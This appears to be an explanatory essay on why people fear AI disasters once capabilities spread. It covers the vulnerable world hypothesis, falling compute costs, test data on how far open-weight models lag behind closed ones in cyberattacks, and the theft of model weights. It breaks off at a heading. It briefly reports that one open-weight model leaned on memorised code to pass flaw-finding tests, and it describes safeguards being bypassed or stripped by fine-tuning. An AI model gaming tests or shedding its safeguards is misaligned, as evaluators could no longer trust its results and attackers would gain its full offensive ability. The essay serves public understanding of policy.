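# Why an unstoppable AI disaster is feared once capabilities spread

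## What is the fear, and what does it assume?

People who fear an unstoppable AI disaster believe that once powerful AI is available to anyone, somebody will use it to cause a catastrophe that no law could have prevented. They might reason that the technology improves every year, so what only a big company can run today will eventually run on everybody's computer. Most people would do nothing terrible with it, but among billions of people, it would take only one hacker, one terrorist group or one fool who doesn't understand what he has switched on. A ban wouldn't help, because the dangerous people would ignore it.

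Official documents discuss parts of this worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from experts from over 30 countries, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. The fear of an unstoppable disaster covers malicious use and the malfunctions that a careless owner might allow. It excludes systemic risks because they can arise without a culprit.

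### Who can get hold of a model

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the file to themselves and let customers use the model only through the developer's own service. The developer of such a closed model can watch how customers use it, cut off those who abuse it, or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The press often calls these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the rest of the training process. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, closed or open.

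Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, list several: outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals and firms can run it without sending private data anywhere, speakers of neglected languages can adapt it, and security teams can use it on their own machines to find weaknesses before an intruder does. That last use shows why AI counts as a dual-use technology, one that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, since a program that finds flaws in a company's software is equally useful to defenders and attackers.

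To stop a model from helping people cause harm, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use for signs of abuse. These safeguards can fail. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Developers can't monitor the use of an open-weight model, because it runs on somebody else's computer. Users can also remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further, at a small fraction of the original cost.

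A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends harm, while a careless one doesn't intend harm but takes too little care to prevent it. An everyday example of carelessness is a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own business on harmless data and weakens the model's safety training without noticing. Tse and colleagues count this among the accident risks of open weights. They leave out the risk that an AI escapes human control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than closed release does.

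### The argument in five steps

The everyday version of the fear runs several claims together. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates them in an essay that argues against the usual conclusion. As Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, summarises it, the reasoning common among people who work on AI safety goes like this:

1. AI keeps getting more capable, in programming and scientific research among other things.
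2. At some point these abilities could make it much easier for people with bad intentions to do massive harm, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new biological weapon.
3. The world contains enough such people, terrorist groups included, that some of them will try.
4. Society has no reliable way at present of preventing the attempts, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people, perhaps more.
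5. Only strict nonproliferation, a policy of keeping such models out of most hands, can manage the risk.

Toner accepts the first four steps as basically right but thinks the fifth is probably wrong, because restricting the most advanced models is a different problem from restricting a fixed level of ability. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, so a government concerned with the frontier has only a few enormous computing centres to watch. The risk of terrorism depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, and the cost of reaching any such level falls steeply after somebody first reaches it. Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end by scrutinising anyone who owned a large plot of land,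 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that permanent nonproliferation would fail and would take away a good deal of people's freedom. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build up defences.

The pessimist on the street and Toner both accept steps 1 to 4, and both doubt that restriction can last forever. They disagree about the words "at present" in step 4. The pessimist thinks society's lack of protection is permanent, while Toner thinks people can change it, though she warns that they may not manage to if AI advances very fast.

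The argument also depends on two further assumptions. The first concerns whether the capability spreads, and how fast. Step 2 is about what AI can do and step 3 is about what certain people want, but neither establishes that those people will get the capability. A model that could help with a biological weapon poses a different risk if anyone can download it than if it stays in one company's data centre. The second assumption is that AI makes the task "much easier" in practice. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. An AI that only repeats what is already in a library gives very little uplift.

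Toner's five steps also concern only bad actors. She sets aside the possibility that AI systems escape human control, and says she is much less hopeful that gradual adaptation would work there, because humanity has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than itself. The steps don't cover careless users either, so fear of them needs a separate argument.

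### Three meanings of "unstoppable"

People who call an AI disaster unstoppable can mean any of three things, and an argument can easily shift from one meaning to another.

They may mean that nobody can withdraw the capability. This is nearly undisputed for published weights. Tse and colleagues describe release as a step that nobody can reverse, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) agrees that developers cannot recall a model after release, though it objects to dividing the field neatly into open and closed. Z.AI endorsed the same point even though it has an interest in openness. But the claim covers only what somebody has published, stolen or independently reproduced. Applying it to a particular danger requires showing that the weights in circulation carry the dangerous capability.

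Or they may mean that nobody can prevent every attempt. The relevant evidence is how many people want to make such an attempt, how many of those have the skill and the materials, and how many the police catch in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the view that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, which is a weaker claim than that prevention is useless. Whether stopping nineteen plots out of twenty is a great achievement or a failure depends on whether the twentieth burns down a warehouse or starts a plague.

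The remaining meaning of "unstoppable" is that nobody can halt the harm once it has begun. This depends on whether the harm spreads unaided, how quickly it spreads, and whether responders can contain or repair it. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, made this the centre of a famous early warning, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He observed that a bomb goes off once, whereas an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can turn into many. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were coming anyway, and that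 ethical guidelines and responsible oversight made more sense than giving up the research. The debate over whether to restrict a technology or prepare for it therefore began well before recent AI models revived it.

A danger can be unstoppable in one or two of the three senses but not in all of them. Nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to make a petrol bomb, and no police force prevents every attempt to throw one, but firefighters can put out the fire. Nobody can halt a nuclear explosion once it has started, but only nine states possess nuclear weapons, and no one has set one off in war since 1945. A disaster is unstoppable in the full sense only if all three claims hold for the same capability, and proving one does not prove the others. Even if nobody can recall a file from the internet, for example, doctors may still be able to contain an epidemic.

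### A world in which nuclear weapons are easy

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most careful philosophical statement of the fear. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

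Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atom bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. These materials are a chokepoint, a scarce input that every bomb project needs and at which governments can stop it. Bostrom asks us to suppose that there had been no chokepoint, and that anybody could make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

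Bostrom then considers possible remedies. Szilard could keep quiet, but others would soon make the same discovery. He could ask colleagues to keep quiet, but then he would have to tell them why. A government could shut the physics departments, but bored and angry physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Foreign scientists would make the discovery anyway. Confiscating all glass and batteries might become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but people would hide some, and broken glass would lie around for decades. Bostrom's optimistic ending has abandoned cities, summary executions and constant surveillance. In his pessimistic ending, society breaks into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

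A calculation by the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests that little besides the chokepoint kept the real world from this. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he works out that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that the same energy would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The bomb is expensive because the right material is hard to obtain, not because of the energy involved, and nobody could have known that in advance without understanding a great deal of physics.

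### The hypothesis and its definitions

From the thought experiment Bostrom moves to a general claim. If technological development continues, the vulnerable world hypothesis says, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is simply the present world order, described by three features:

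- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. Murder is against the law everywhere and still happens.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and so no dependable way of solving problems that require states to act together when their vital security interests are at stake.
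- People and states have diverse motives. Many act out of ordinary self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

The threat of punishment does not stop the apocalyptic residual, because deterrence works only on people who mind being caught. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every culprit afterwards.

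By "devastation" Bostrom means harm no smaller than killing 15 per cent of humanity, or cutting the world's economic output by more than half for over ten years. This threshold is far below human extinction but still extremely high. Fifteen per cent is well over a billion people today and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Even the Great Depression probably shrank the world economy by no more than 15 per cent, and output had largely returned to its old level a few years later. Bostrom chose a harm grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, including the far-reaching surveillance he goes on to discuss.

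Showing that AI could cause a catastrophe in Toner's sense does not show that it could threaten civilization. An attack that killed a hundred thousand people would meet Toner's threshold and be one of the worst crimes in history, but the death toll would have to be more than ten thousand times as high to meet Bostrom's.

### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability. In some, powerful states have an incentive to strike first, or millions of people each do a little damage that adds up. The fear of the hacker and the terrorist matches his Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that devastation is extremely likely in the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world where preventive policing and global governance are weak and people's motives vary widely. The devastation would come from the "apocalyptic residual", the people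 who would act to destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too.

Under this definition, the more damage a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause while the world still counts as vulnerable. Bostrom illustrates this with three scenarios.

| Scenario in Bostrom | Effort behind one incident | Damage from one incident | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, in an afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb, enough for a city | Definitely |
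| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | One bulky device of a few kilotons | Perhaps not quite |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A biological agent that kills billions after one release | Yes |

The two "moderately easy" cases require the same team and year of work. With the bombs, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction, although a well-resourced terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. With the pathogen, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years, since one success anywhere is enough. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, are real examples of groups that would try.

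The danger of everyone having an AI model depends on what the model helps people do. If it lets almost anybody knock out a company's computers, attackers would have to succeed an enormous number of times before they threatened a whole civilization, and defenders could learn from each success. A model that helped a handful of skilled people make a pandemic pathogen might be far harder to exploit but far more harmful.

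A careless user who ignores a known warning fits neither Type-1 nor Type-0 in Bostrom's scheme. A Type-1 vulnerability depends on people who want destruction. Type-0 covers accidents, but only those caused by technologies with a hidden danger that even responsible, well-coordinated people would miss. The first atomic test would have been an example if it had set fire to the atmosphere.

### Is the hypothesis true?

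Bostrom considers it an open question whether the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open. He calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any capability will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under present institutions. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. He also argues that the answer depends on more than physics, though he says he once made the mistake of thinking otherwise. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on what people's immune systems can fight off at the time. If that is right, a society can become more or less vulnerable to the same technology, depending on how prepared it is.

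The economist Robin Hanson was less impressed by an early version of Bostrom's paper. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) noted that many people in the technology world claimed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He also cited the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. Extreme and unlikely scenarios can be used to argue for more government power, he wrote, but equally extreme ones can be used to argue for less, and it is very hard to weigh one set against the other. He complained that Bostrom had looked for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance but not for unfamiliar dangers. Bostrom partly concedes this, saying in the paper that he will hardly discuss the downsides.

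Hanson added to his post a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that one person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also added remarks by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had commented on Bostrom's drafts. Sandberg reported that an index of weapon lethality rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. He had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

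These points are stronger objections to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable than to Bostrom's own argument. In his imagined history, the harm done by lone individuals would not have risen until someone connected the battery. A lack of increase so far therefore doesn't rule out a black ball, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular technology is one. Hanson is right that imagined cases alone can't meet that burden.

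Sandberg's remark about support teams bears most directly on AI. If small groups have remained weak because serious weapons take many specialists, a model that did the specialists' work would remove what has kept the graph flat. Toner's list includes this possibility as step 2. The figures from 2012 and 2018 predate the models in question, so they cannot show whether it has happened. Trials that measure uplift are better evidence.

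## How quickly does a new capability become available to everyone?

A capability that one company has today can reach everyone else in two ways. Other developers can reproduce it, and the cost of doing so falls until even small organisations can afford it. Or a developer that has already reproduced it can publish the weights, so that nobody else has to pay for the training. It takes years for reproduction to become possible on a small budget, while publication has lately taken four to eight months, although testers disagree about how closely the open-weight models match the originals.

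### Why the frontier gets dearer while old abilities get cheaper

Developers have improved their best models largely by spending more on them, and each new record-setting model tends to cost more than the last. Toner notes that a cluster for training a frontier model may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips.

Matching an earlier AI system's performance gets cheaper over time because researchers find algorithms that need less computation and chip makers sell more computation per dollar. Later developers also spend less on failed experiments than the first did, because they know the goal is reachable and often know roughly how to reach it from published papers and released models.

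The Chinese developer Z.AI shows how much a model can improve without a new base model. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced a much stronger GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis from Italy, quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo reports that two earlier models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, also share a base model, but only GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's closed model Opus across his bug-finding tests.

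Because of these two cost trends, Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Export controls on chips can plausibly reduce the number of organisations able to build a frontier cluster. But Toner argues that they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, and an older capability may require no more than that. She estimates that a capability that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

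### From $100 million to $100,000

Suppose reproducing a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, which hardly anyone but large companies and governments can pay. At $100,000, a small firm or a well-funded sect could afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year, this thousandfold drop will take log 1,000 divided by log *r* years.

Estimates of *r* differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, so on these figures the thousandfold fall could take anything from about four years to nearly twelve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates about sixfold a year. The highest figures, 16-fold and 60-fold, come from the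 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and describe how fast latecomers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached. The gap between MIRI's two figures suggests how uncertain they are.

| Yearly fall in cost | Estimate | Years from $100 million to $100,000 | Years from $100 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 | 10.5 |
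| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The table assumes that the rate holds for years and applies to the dangerous skill, and nobody has established either. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, which is a very different task from breaking into a power company's systems. Their rate also covers only algorithms, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait somewhat, while the cost of salaries and failed experiments could lengthen it.

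Even the slowest estimate in the table is a problem for a plan to keep a capability scarce permanently. Which estimate is right matters a great deal for a plan to prepare for its spread, because a country that has to replace the control systems in its power stations could do much more in six years than in twenty months.

Using a capability also gets cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had OpenAI's models try to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each success, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168. The cost of this task fell by about 60% between two versions of the same product, though one pair of models on one network is too little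 evidence for a yearly rate.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

People who don't want to pay to train a model can wait for someone else to release an open-weight one. This wait is called the capability lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Testers usually estimate the lag by giving the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of older closed models. They then find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two models' release dates.

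In May 2026, Epoch AI put the overall lag at about four months. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The two organisations used different collections of tests. The lag can also vary by subject within a single model. CAISI (2026) later found that GLM-5.2 resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability, but resembled Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber skills.

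Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the most detailed public measurements of the lag. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. The result is based on two quite different kinds of test.

The first used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. They ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched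 a closed model five months older.

AISI tested longer operations on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline range for the lag and much closer to CAISI's figure of eight months.

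AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. A partial answer came within weeks, after Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, up from GLM-5.2's 24, on a test of developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models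 by a wide margin* reports. Those models could run code of their own choosing on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after the April models. For somebody who owns a copy and can keep trying, a success rate of one in ten may be nearly as useful as six in ten. In a real network, though, the nine failures might alert defenders, which AISI's range doesn't have.

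Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed in August, and the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months is the low end of AISI's July range and suggests that the lag did not grow much after the April jump, though one model is weak evidence for a trend.

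The British government's planning assumes that the lag will hold. In December 2026, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre put it at four to six months and expected open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Astra's break-ins at Zero Energy suggest what capabilities people could then download. However, Help Net Security notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Haigh also cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

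### Why the tests disagree

Several organisations tested GLM-5.3, and their results range from slightly ahead of the best closed models to far behind them. In the table, Z.AI's own figures come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The figures from Anthropic and the security firm Irregular come from The Straits Times, and those from A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, come from Infosecurity Magazine.

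| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Detect flaws in software | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| A Security | Find flaws planted in web applications | 86% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |
| Anthropic | Develop working attacks on software flaws | 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |
| Z.AI | Build exploits for browser flaws | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.AI | Develop as many attacks as possible in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
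| Irregular | Carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of task. Open-weight models have caught up at finding flaws, which is the easiest part of an attack. They fall behind at turning a flaw into a working exploit, and further behind at stringing many steps together. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's scenarios, in which a model had to choose its own attack path, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

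A comparison by the testing company Vals in November 2026 fits this pattern, although the overall gap was smaller. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency relaying a report in *Wired*, Vals used two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website, and in the other, which was harder, it had to compromise one company to reach a second. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of all objectives, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers may use, completed 81 per cent. DeepSeek's model did as well or slightly better on some trials. In the harder scenario, it reached 21 of 31 objectives, against 27 for OpenAI's model. Vals tested only two environments, so the eight-point difference isn't a general measure of the gap between open and closed models.

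People also misunderstand each other because some measure the lag in months and others compare scores. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long, so a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. If the frontier speeds up, that difference grows even when the lag in months stays the same. This may be why AISI could report a narrowing lag in July and, the same month, find Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best closed models.

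Token budgets affect models' scores more than they affect the lag. According to Help Net Security, AISI warned that if it lifted the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models would succeed too often for it to reliably estimate the longest task they could do. But when AISI repeated its open-weight comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

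The same number of tokens, however, costs very different amounts depending on the model. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Vals found a similar difference, with each attempt costing $2 to $3 for DeepSeek and $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Extra attempts help a lot, but only on tasks the cheaper model sometimes completes.

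A model's test results also depend on the tester's effort. Engineers usually run a model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, records its progress and, if there are several models, divides the work among them. Improving the harness can bring out abilities that a plain test misses, which researchers call elicitation. Iozzo found that a good harness closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Opus on harder bug-finding problems. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that smaller open models in sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities.

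Schneier's example is about finding flaws, where a simple test already shows little difference. It doesn't show that a harness could have given Kimi K3 the exploit skills it failed to demonstrate in all 41 cases. Still, the official numbers are probably too low. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and so may slightly underestimate them, and Irregular tested GLM-5.3 exactly as Z.AI had released it. Once the weights are out, an attacker can fine-tune the model and improve the harness for as long as he likes. Toner worries that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

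Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes the most practical demonstration so far, a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The security company Tenzai won it using Z.AI's open-weight models. This is good evidence that experts can get excellent results from a free model, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with the same model.

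Who ran the test also matters. Z.AI has an interest in a good score, though it also published the exploit tests on which its model did badly. A Security reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of planted flaws, against 86 per cent for the best of the five closed models it tried. Each test network contained 14 flaws, so the difference is about one flaw per network, and the five included no Anthropic model. Two other companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 to be on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On AISI's broader set of tasks, the same model was at least four months behind. The institutes have less to sell and say more about their methods, so their figures deserve more weight than those of a vendor with one benchmark.

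A model's memory of its training data can distort even a careful test. Irregular separately asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately introduced into open-source software. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as confirmation. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. A score obtained partly from memory is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

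The official comparisons make the closed models look further ahead than they are for a criminal. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything those models could do, but ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any task in the joint test. A criminal can only use the closed models he can get to help him, and compared with those, the free model may already be the better tool.

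### Computing power as an advantage

When a large model is released for anyone to download, most people cannot yet run it at home. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, while a high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes. Running it quickly takes a server with many specialised chips, which few individuals own.

People without a powerful enough machine can rent one or pay a hosting company by the token. AISI ran the open-weight models through companies other than their developers, and at the prices it quotes, a long simulated attack costs less than a tank of petrol. Within months of a closed model's release, then, anyone with some technical skill and a little money can use an open-weight equivalent on a rented machine. Running it unobserved on a personal computer takes longer, perhaps the couple of years that Toner suggests, because someone must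 first build a much smaller model with the same ability.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue more generally in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency gains let more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect). The same gains also let everyone get more out of the computing power they already have, including the companies that have the most (the performance effect). A discovery that lets a university train last year's best model also lets a company with a giant cluster train a better one. The biggest investors should therefore usually reach new capabilities first, which gives them and their governments time to study the dangers before the capabilities spread.

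David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States led China by only six to nine months. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt good benchmark scores mean Chinese companies have solved their shortage of computing power. Computing power also matters after training, because an organisation with more chips can run more copies of a model and let each one work for longer. In AISI's tests, models got further along the attack path in long runs. A large software company could search its own code with thousands of copies, while a lone attacker could afford only a few.

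None of this stops the spread of a fixed capability, and Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that governments must prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. Their argument implies that some will have a lead, but whether that protects anyone depends on how they use it. Toner has heard colleagues argue that the newest model can always defend against the last one, for example by developing vaccines against viruses designed with an older model. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. However capable the model that designs a vaccine, the vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured. If that takes longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber skills, attackers may have their model before the vaccine is ready.

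## Can a model be kept secret, taken back or made harmless?

A company's lead lasts only while its model stays on its own computers. The company may publish the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 and, according to The Decoder, Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Somebody may steal them. Or a competitor may send the model millions of questions through its public service and train another model on the answers. So far, only publication is known to have made complete near-frontier models available to everyone.

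### Stealing the weights

To steal a model, a thief has to copy the weights file out of the developer's network. Toner (2026) estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model takes up several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to smuggle out. The thief would get the model's full abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

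The usual measure of how well a developer protects its models comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each. A developer has reached a level if its defences can probably defeat attackers of the matching class.

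| Security level | Attackers it should defeat | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

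Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to level 3 security, which means withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. A commitment doesn't show that a developer's defences have been tested. Research they cite suggests that AI data centres may be unable to hold off the best-resourced attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supplies would probably take years, and private firms don't see governments' classified intelligence about likely attackers. On this evidence, a careful laboratory may be able to keep its weights from a criminal gang but probably can't count on keeping them from a major intelligence service.

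By December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, and none of the thefts Toner described in April 2026 was of weights. Thieves have taken other valuable information. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information while he worked at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American companies. The weights of a leading model might take up about as much space, so their size is poor protection. Toner notes that a valuable training technique may fit into a sentence, and that researchers take such knowledge with them when they change employers.

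Theft alone doesn't make a model available to everyone. An intelligence service that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret and not share the model. The danger to the public comes mainly from a thief who sells the file or posts it online.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

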